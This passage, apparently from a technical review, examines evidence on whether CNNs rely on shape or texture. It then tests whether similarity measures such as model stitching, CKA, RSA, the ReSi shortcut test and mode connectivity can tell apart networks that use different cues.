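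Part of the disagreement is over how shape and texture are defined. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the structure of an object's parts as shape. A network that recognises cats by their eyes and ears could therefore be relying on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues define it, while making little use of the cat's overall outline.

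Shuffling also adds artificial edges where patches meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only them onto intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the edges alone and 6.9% with shuffled patches. The edges may therefore account for about half the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. None of these tests included a network trained on Stylized ImageNet.

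Another problem is that the two kinds of suppression may not be equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. However, these percentages come from different scales and may not reflect how recognisable an object is. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measurements, although the object is just as easy to recognise.

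### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues put both kinds of suppression on a common scale by estimating how well the categories can still be told apart. They described each image with a fixed set of wavelet features, which record patterns at several scales and positions. They then used the original photographs to find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories. If $z_i$ is image $i$ in the resulting space, $\mu_k$ is the mean of category $k$, $n_k$ is its number of images and $\mu$ is the overall mean, the separation is

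$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \|\mu_k - \mu\|^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \|z_i - \mu_k\|^2}$$

The numerator grows as the categories move apart, and the denominator grows as the images within each category spread out. The Semantic Degradation Index is the share of this separation that a suppression method removes:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

The researchers suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth distortion, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. This suggests that the CNNs relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

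Replacing the cut-up patches with a smooth distortion may have done more to reverse the result than matching the damage did. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each method, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion, and four of the five CNNs lost more to blur. However, Burgert and colleagues report similar patterns when they use Gaussian blur and rotate the patches instead of shuffling them.

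The index may also be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues fitted the space to the same 800 original photographs that they used to calculate $J_{\text{original}}$, after reducing the features to as many as 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions, some of the original separation could be accidental, and any change to the images would then reduce it. SDI may therefore partly measure how much an image has changed rather than how much information about its category it has lost. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the methods, networks, dataset and features they used.

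Jiang and colleagues did not test this approach on a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, which would have been useful. In the original study, Geirhos and colleagues found that such a network performed better than an ordinary one under almost every kind of distortion they tried, but worse under blur. They suggest that it may rely on sharp edges, which blur removes. This gives some reason to doubt the approach. Judged by sensitivity to blur, the network trained on randomised textures would seem to rely on texture more than the ordinary one does.

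### How much the stylised images changed

Kim and colleagues measured shape and texture separately, so a score for one cue does not depend on the other. They used ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, with 300 images per class. The shape images show white contours on black, and the texture images are made of rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

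For each image, the researchers ranked all the classes by the network's output and noted the rank $r_i$ of the right one. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of the reciprocal ranks over its $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network scores 1 if it always ranks the right class first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. This measure avoids a weakness of the preference ratio, which is the same for a network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures as for one that recognises 8% and 2%.

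A large rise in shape preference does not prove that a network has become better at using shape. Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained on images with small changes chosen to mislead them (adversarial training). The most strongly trained of these chose shape about 74% of the time on the cue-conflict images but were less sensitive to shape than the ordinary network.

The next table gives both measures for ResNet-50s trained on ordinary and stylised images. The accuracies and the 81% come from Geirhos and colleagues. The other figures come from Kim and colleagues, who did not test the network trained only on stylised images after ImageNet pretraining.

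| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Shape preference in conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 81% | – | – |
| Both together | 74.6% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The ordinary network and the one trained on both datasets differ by 1.5 points in accuracy. Their shape preferences differ by about 15 points, much less than the change from 22% to 81%, but the difference in shape sensitivity is clear. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.555 to 0.572 for the ordinary network and 0.717 to 0.735 for the other. These intervals do not include variation between seeds because there is only one network of each kind.

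In the last row, further training on ordinary photographs returned the preference almost to its starting point, but shape sensitivity remained well above the ordinary network's. The network had apparently kept much of its ability to recognise shapes, even though it usually classified images by texture when the two conflicted.

Kim and colleagues criticise the cue-conflict images for not showing a significant effect of shape-focused training (p = 0.181). Their test covered only three networks, including the one in the last row, and left out the stylised network, which scored 81%. It therefore gives little evidence about whether the images can detect a large change.

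Both tests support the claim that training data can change how a fixed architecture uses shape and texture, but they give different starting points for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape preference is 22% on the cue-conflict images but about 50% if calculated from Kim and colleagues' two sensitivities. The 50% figure is not neutral either, because the shape and texture images come from different classes, which Kim and colleagues selected for having one distinctive cue. When they tried less distinctive classes, the effect of shape-focused training was no longer significant (p = 0.919).

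## What the variants show about measures of similarity between networks

Two networks might recognise birds equally well, one by shape and the other by plumage. Smith and colleagues argue that a good similarity measure should rate these networks as different. Researchers normally can't check whether a measure does this because they don't know which cues the networks use, but they largely know the cues when they train the networks on dataset variants. Two Digit networks rely on the same cue and differ only in seed, while a Digit network and a Colour network solve the same target task with different cues. A measure that detects cues should therefore score the first pair as more similar.

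This tests only the order of the scores, because nobody knows how similar a Digit and a Colour network should be on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers use two main types of measure to compare networks. Functional measures, such as model stitching, test whether one network's activations can replace another's without a loss of performance. Representational measures compare how two networks' activations arrange the same set of inputs.

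### How model stitching works

Stitching two networks of the same architecture takes four steps:

1. Cut the sender $A$ and the receiver $B$ after the same layer $l$.
2. Join the sender's early layers to the receiver's late layers through a small new layer $s$, the stitch. The stitched network is $B_{>l} \circ s \circ A_{\le l}$.
3. Freeze all the other weights and train only the stitch, using the labels of the target task.
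4. Compare the stitched network's accuracy on test data with that of the receiver alone. If it is at least as high, the two networks count as compatible at layer $l$.

Smith and colleagues' stitch is a 1 × 1 convolution with a normalisation step before and after it. At each position in the activation maps, the convolution replaces the sender's channel values with weighted sums of them, using the same weights at every position. With 64 channels, it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. The stitch is this simple so that it can translate between two networks without learning the task itself.

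Researchers often take compatibility between two networks as evidence that they capture similar information. Smith and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, who expected stitching to fail between networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations.

### Stitching colour into shape

Smith and colleagues joined Colour networks to a Digit receiver at five points in ResNet-18, using the Correlated digits, and found them compatible at all five. When joined before the first residual block, the stitched network was 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.5% for a Digit network stitched to itself. By this measure, the Colour network's early layers work slightly better with the Digit receiver than the receiver's own early layers do.

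The five points provide different amounts of evidence. At the first point, the sender contributes only one convolution and a pooling step. A Colour network has little opportunity to discard shape information in those two steps, so the receiver may still get the information it normally uses.

At the last point, the receiver contributes only its final linear classifier, a matrix $W$ with one row per class. If $z$ is the sender's activation and the stitch computes $Sz + b$, the output is

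$$W(Sz + b) = (WS)z + Wb$$

If the ten rows of $W$ are linearly independent, $S$ can be chosen to make $WS$ equal any given matrix of the right size, so the stitched network can implement any linear classifier of the sender's activations. Compatibility at this point shows that the label is decodable from the sender, and would show the same with almost any receiver.

The middle points are more informative, because the sender has processed the image and the receiver still has several fixed nonlinear layers. The Colour networks were compatible there too. But they could still have passed on some shape information, since a network may represent a cue it doesn't use.

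The experiment described earlier joined Colour-Only senders to greyscale receivers using only plain coloured squares, so no shape information could reach the receivers. The stitched networks reached 100% at every point, above the receivers' own 99.0%. This is less surprising given that a sender with random, untrained weights also reached 100%. Colours are so easy to tell apart that they remain distinct after passing through untrained layers.

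Untrained senders also beat the Digit receiver's own accuracy on the Correlated digits, though by less than the trained Colour and Correlated senders did. A sender could therefore count as compatible in these experiments without having learned anything.

Smith and colleagues estimated the rank of the activations in the receiver's first layer after the stitch, which indicates how many independent directions the activations vary in. For stitches before the second and third residual blocks, the rank differed clearly between Digit and Correlated senders, though both were compatible with the receiver. Rank describes activations only roughly, but the difference shows that the stitch had not made the two senders equivalent.

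### Stitching noise

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender with random numbers. They drew one random point in activation space for each of the ten classes and added noise around it to generate 6,000 training and 1,000 test examples per class. A stitch trained on these clusters was compatible with the Digit receiver at every stitching point.

Linear algebra predicts this at the last point. The activations there have 512 dimensions, and ten random vectors in such a space are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear map can then send each of them to any chosen location, including one that the receiver assigns to the right class.

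Success at earlier points was not guaranteed. Before the second residual block, the activations have 64 channels of 7 × 7 values. To turn ten given patterns into ten others, the stitch would have to satisfy 490 equations for each output channel with only 64 weights and an offset. Evidently it didn't have to produce particular patterns, because many different activations lead the receiver to the same answer.

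Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever those clusters are based on. They tested this by widening the noise around each point. With a greyscale receiver that was 98% accurate on its own, stitched accuracy fell from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. The radius alone therefore determined whether the noise counted as compatible.

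They also cut a single network in two and stitched it back together with shifted labels, so that the stitch had to turn the sender's 0 into the receiver's 1. This often worked, especially in later layers. The stitch therefore joined different representations, since a network has to represent a 0 and a 1 differently to distinguish them.

Noise did not stitch reliably into every receiver. In VGG19, the results for Colour and Colour-Only receivers varied widely. For the worst case, Smith and colleagues retrained the stitch from several starting points and got accuracies between about 40% and 80%. It is unclear whether the noise was incompatible with this network or training failed to find a good stitch.

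### Ordinary and stylised photographs

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on Stylized ImageNet. The table lists the stitched network's accuracy at six points, from earliest to latest, and the accuracy it had to match. The last row is for noise with one cluster for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Sender and receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | To match |
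|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary into stylised | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised into ordinary | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Noise into ordinary | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

The ordinary network was compatible with the stylised one at four of the six points, but the stylised network was not compatible with the ordinary one at any of them. The gap in accuracy between the two networks may explain why the stylised network failed, and it probably explains the ordinary network's four successes too. The ordinary network is more accurate on the test photographs, so the score in the first row rises as it supplies more of the layers. Its two failures are at the earliest points, where it supplies the fewest layers.

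The test in the second row is too hard. It required the stitched network to classify stylised images as accurately as the ordinary network classifies ordinary ones, but even the complete stylised network gets only 56.2% of stylised images right. Every point would have passed if the threshold had been the ordinary network's accuracy on stylised images, which is 7.2%.

If the rows of the receiver's classifier are linearly independent, then by the argument about $W$ above, the stitch at the sixth point could have reproduced the stylised network's own classifier and scored 56.2%. It scored 49.2%, so at least seven points of the shortfall come from how the stitch was trained. Smith and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs and did not tune the settings.

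### Information about the label and about the input

Smith and colleagues conclude that compatibility does not show that two networks capture similar information. Whether they are right depends on what the information is about.

Almudévar and Ortega provide the mathematics. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's activations, $Z_2$ the receiver's and $Y$ the label. They prove that, if the stitch can be any function and the receiver makes the best possible use of its activations, stitching loses nothing exactly when

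$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0$$

The condition means that once $Z_1$ is known, $Z_2$ gives no further information about the label. It does not involve the input. Two networks that carry the same information about the input also carry the same information about any label computed from that input, but networks that carry the same information about a label can differ in what information they carry about the input.

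On the Correlated digits, a perfect Colour network's activations $Z_C$ already determine the label, so a Digit network's activations $Z_D$ cannot add anything:

$$I(Z_D; Y \mid Z_C) \le H(Y \mid Z_C) = 0$$

The same is true of any two perfect networks, whichever cues they use. So the target-task condition, which makes the networks worth comparing, also makes them compatible in theory. Real stitches are much more limited than the theorem assumes, but Smith and colleagues found experimentally that a simple stitch is often enough.

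This supports their conclusion if "information" means patterns in the input, as they use the word. But the networks do share information about the label. On the Correlated digits, colour and shape determine each other, so perfect Colour and Digit activations share 3.32 bits. On images with random colours, they might share none. Even the noise clusters carry the full 3.32 bits, because Smith and colleagues assigned one to each class.

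Almudévar and Ortega also show that one successful stitch does not establish that two networks are similar, even with respect to the label. Stitching has to work in both directions, and they recommend taking the lower of the two scores. By that score, the ordinary and stylised ResNet-50s would be less similar than the first row of the table suggests. The score would not separate Colour from Digit networks, because Smith and colleagues could stitch those in both directions.

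### Matching the receiver instead of the label

A stitch trained on labels is free to produce any activations that lead to the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that this freedom is the main problem. They compared the usual method with direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations:

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| s(A_{\le l}(x)) - B_{\le l}(x) \right\|$$

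Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched each network's layers to one another. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching always did, but the usual method, which trains the stitch on labels, did so for only 64% of layers in the ResNet-18s and 24% in the transformers. They think training on labels produces activations that are unlike any the receiving layers normally get but still lead to the right answer.

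Direct matching does not solve the problem of cues, however. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026), a later version of the stitching study discussed above, reports that direct matching also rated networks with different cues as highly similar in deep layers. This makes sense if both networks' deep activations form one cluster per class. When the cues agree, both networks put the same images into the same clusters, and a linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

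Athanasiadis and colleagues' remedy is to change the images on which the stitch is trained. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until they have an image $x'$ that the sender represents almost identically:

$$\frac{\| A_{\le l}(x') - A_{\le l}(x) \|}{\| A_{\le l}(x) \|} \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They train the stitch on these new images to match the receiver's response to them, and then test it on ordinary images.

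Coloured digits show why this might work, although the experiment did not use them. Suppose the sender is a Colour network and $x$ is a 7 on its usual background. The new image $x'$ must keep the background colour, but it can have meaningless speckles instead of the digit. A Digit receiver might classify the speckles as a 3 or an 8. Because the sender represents $x'$ and $x$ alike, a stitch that learns to reproduce this answer will also give it for the real 7. If the sender were a Digit network, $x'$ would have to preserve whatever the sender uses to recognise a 7, and a receiver that used the same features would still classify $x'$ as a 7.

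The main experiment used ResNet-18s, with a receiver trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The four senders were the receiver itself, a network with a different seed, a network that had first learned without labels, and a network trained on photographs with added pixels that indicated the class. For the pixel network, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on photographs with these pixels, which both networks classify well. On plain photographs, the pixel network did barely better than chance.

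They measured how well the stitched network's class probabilities $h(x)$ agreed with the receiver's $g(x)$:

$$\frac{g(x) \cdot h(x)}{\max\left(g(x) \cdot g(x),\; h(x) \cdot h(x)\right)}$$

This measure is 1 if the two networks' class probabilities are identical and 0 if they put all their probability on different classes. It is stricter than comparing accuracy, because two networks can be equally accurate but wrong on different images.

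With ordinary training images, agreement with the pixel network was high in the deep layers, whether the stitch learned from labels, from the receiver's outputs or from its activations. Agreement soon fell to chance with the new images as the join moved deeper. The fall was faster for each successive sender in the order listed above, as the researchers expected.

One exception was a stitch trained on the new images with the correct labels, which did about as well as one trained on ordinary images. If the new images were unusable, this stitch should have failed too. They therefore still contained what the sender needed, and the drop came from the receiver's different response to them.

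### When the stitch learns a shortcut

The stitch is a trained layer, so it can learn a shortcut that neither network uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes and a receiver trained on plain CIFAR-10. Neither network had been trained on images with the added pixels, but the stitch was. To see whether the stitch relied on the pixels, the researchers compared agreement on normally marked test images with agreement on images whose pixels indicated the wrong class.

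Ordinary stitching relied on the pixels under every training objective, most strongly when their position was fixed. With the new training images, the effect was much smaller and often close to zero, except when the stitch was trained on the labels. A high stitching score can therefore partly reflect a cue in the comparison data that is unrelated to either network.

### How far to trust the new test

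Identically represented images address the weakness that Smith and colleagues found, but two networks could score low on this test even if they use the same cue on real photographs. The new images start as noise, and many may look nothing like a photograph, so the networks could respond to them differently.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which they had trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the input. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairs, including ordinary networks that differed only in seed. Those ordinary networks had the same training data and presumably similar cues, so their lower agreement probably reflects quirks in how each network responds to unusual images. Anyone using agreement to compare networks' cues should therefore use pairs that differ only in seed as a baseline.

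The results were broadly similar in VGG-16 and two vision transformers, but not every version of the method was reliable. In the larger transformer, a stitch trained to match the receiver's outputs failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network, although leaving the activations unchanged would have worked perfectly. The researchers found no version that was best for all architectures.

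Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that no "oracle" of functional similarity exists. They judge their method by whether its scores match intuition, and they also relied on intuition to order the four senders. Using networks with known cues only partly fills this gap. It gives reason to expect the pixel network to score lower than a network with a different seed, but not to score exactly at chance.

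The pixel network is also an extreme case, since it can hardly classify photographs without the pixels. A series of networks that rely on the pixels to different degrees would be a more demanding test. A good measure should give gradually lower scores as that reliance increases, instead of just separating the two extremes.

### Comparing activations directly

Representational measures don't need a stitch. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $P$ and $Q$ contain two networks' activations for the same images, with one row per image and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. The linear version of CKA is

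$$\text{CKA}(P, Q) = \frac{\|Q^\top P\|_F^2}{\|P^\top P\|_F \, \|Q^\top Q\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks arrange the images in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale.

A Colour network could have a last layer with one unit for each colour, and a Digit network could have one with a unit for each digit. On the Correlated test images, the red unit would be active exactly when the 0 unit is, and likewise for the other pairs, so $P = Q$ and CKA would be 1. If the same two networks were tested on a large balanced set with random colours, every colour unit would be uncorrelated with every digit unit, so $Q^\top P$ and CKA would both be 0.

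Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, has the same problem. It calculates how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images and correlates the two lists of similarities. In this example, the same pairs of Correlated images produce similar activations in both networks, so RSA gives a perfect score. Smith and colleagues cite Dujmović and colleagues (2022), who built artificial datasets and argued that RSA cannot distinguish networks that encode different features. The example suggests one way this can happen, and that images with conflicting cues might reveal the difference.

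### The shortcut test in ReSi

The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues uses such images. Its shortcut test has groups of five networks, and the groups differ in how often an added cue indicates the correct label during training. The cue is the coloured dot described earlier for photographs and an extra token at the start for sentences. All networks process the same test inputs with random cues, and each measure compares their last-layer activations. A measure passes if its similarity scores are higher for networks from the same group than for networks from different groups.

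The score is the area under the precision-recall curve when all pairs of networks are ranked from most to least similar. It measures how consistently pairs from the same group rank above pairs from different groups. Three groups of five networks give 105 pairs, 30 of them within a group. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.29 (30/105).

For ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, 12 of the 24 measures scored 1.00 and another five scored at least 0.97. For the language model BERT on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, no measure scored above 0.64, and 14 scored below 0.40. The table shows six of the measures. Its last column comes from another test in the benchmark, in which the groups of BERT networks differ in how many training labels were random.

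| Measure | What it compares | ResNet-18, shortcut | BERT, shortcut | BERT, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | overall arrangement of the inputs | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| RSA | similarities between pairs of inputs | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | distance left after the best rotation | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Aligned cosine | angles left after the best rotation | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
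| Jaccard | each input's ten nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Magnitude difference | length of the average activation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The low scores for BERT could mean that the measures miss a real difference, or that networks in the same group are no more alike internally than networks in different groups. The groups do behave differently, because Klabunde and colleagues kept only groups with clearly separate accuracies. The measures can also detect some differences between BERT networks, as the score of 0.99 for random labels shows.

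But two networks can behave differently even when their activations are similar overall. A network's output depends on both the activations that enter the final classifier layer and that layer's weights, so the networks could differ mainly in how much weight the classifier gives to the cue. Retraining only the classifier, as described earlier, can change a network's reliance on a shortcut without changing those activations.

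The benchmark's design makes the grouping even less certain for BERT. Klabunde and colleagues trained the ResNet-18s from scratch, but started the BERT networks from public versions pretrained with different seeds, because further training on a small task changes BERT relatively little. Differences in pretraining may therefore separate two networks in the same group more than the shortcut separates the groups.

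Suppose all three groups started from the same five pretrained networks. Then 15 of the 75 pairs from different groups would share a starting point. If a measure rated those 15 as the most similar of all and ranked every other pair perfectly, it would score only about 0.46.

I therefore think the problem is at least as likely to lie in the assumed grouping as in the measures. The benchmark also includes networks based on ALBERT, a relative of BERT, and these all start from the same pretrained version. If differences in pretraining are the main problem, the measures should separate the ALBERT groups better. Either way, the BERT result is discouraging for anyone who wants to detect cues, because real networks often differ in pretraining too.

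The perfect scores for ResNet-18 also do not establish that the measures detect the cue, because the groups differ in accuracy on the test images, as discussed earlier, and a measure could separate them by that difference alone. Random dots also make the task easier, since networks that rely on the dots will group the test images by dot colour. The result does not show that the same measures would work on images whose dots all matched the class.

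Athanasiadis and colleagues tried to make CKA less dependent on the test images by calculating it on identically represented images. This revealed differences that ordinary CKA had missed, but the scores were sometimes far from stitching scores on similar images.

### Paths between weights

Networks with the same architecture can also be compared through their weights. Each network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each point has a loss. Earlier research found that separately trained networks are often connected by simple paths along which the loss stays low. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether this still holds when the networks rely on different cues.

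The simplest path between the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is a straight line:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

A quadratic path curves towards a third point $\theta_{12}$, which the researchers choose by training so that the loss along the path is low:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\left[(1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_{12}\right] + t\left[(1-t)\,\theta_{12} + t\,\theta_2\right]$$

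Two networks are connected along a path if the loss along it never rises above the linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. A rise above that level is called a barrier.

Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small box whose position indicated the class, and others on photographs without the box. They then removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it and replaced the photograph. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both are insensitive to the same set of such changes. By this definition, two Colour networks that read different pixels could still be similar, because the result depends on which changes the experimenter tests.

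Quadratic paths joined networks trained with and without the box, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers matched up the units of the two networks. They matched the units because their arbitrary order could have been part of the reason no straight path was found. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing its output.

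Lubana and colleagues prove that some low-loss path always joins two networks if they have enough spare weights, so its existence is little evidence that the networks use the same cues. The researchers also conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of units. They prove this for a simplified model with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. In practice, the method for matching units could miss a good match, making two similar networks look dissimilar.

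The conjecture does not work in reverse. If two linear models both solve a task perfectly, so that $W_1x = y$ and $W_2x = y$ for every training example, then

$$\left[(1-t)W_1 + tW_2\right]x = y$$

for every $t$. A straight path joins them even if one uses colour and the other shape. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the two cues are about equally complex.

They also used straight paths to study whether further training removes a shortcut. They started with ResNet-18s trained on data in which 60% of the photographs had the box, and trained them further on 2,500 photographs without it. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed connected to their starting point by a straight path. The table compares this further training with retraining only the last layer, and with a method that deliberately creates a barrier on the straight path while training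 the network to represent images similarly with and without the box. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Further training | No box | Box moved at random | Box kept, photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| With a barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

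In the last column, a high figure means that the network followed the box. After ordinary further training, the networks classified clean photographs well but still followed the box when it was present. Networks trained with the barrier method almost completely ignored it. This fits the idea that a straight path tends to join networks that use the same cue. But the method also penalised differences between the network's average activations for images with and without the box, and Lubana and colleagues found that both parts were needed.
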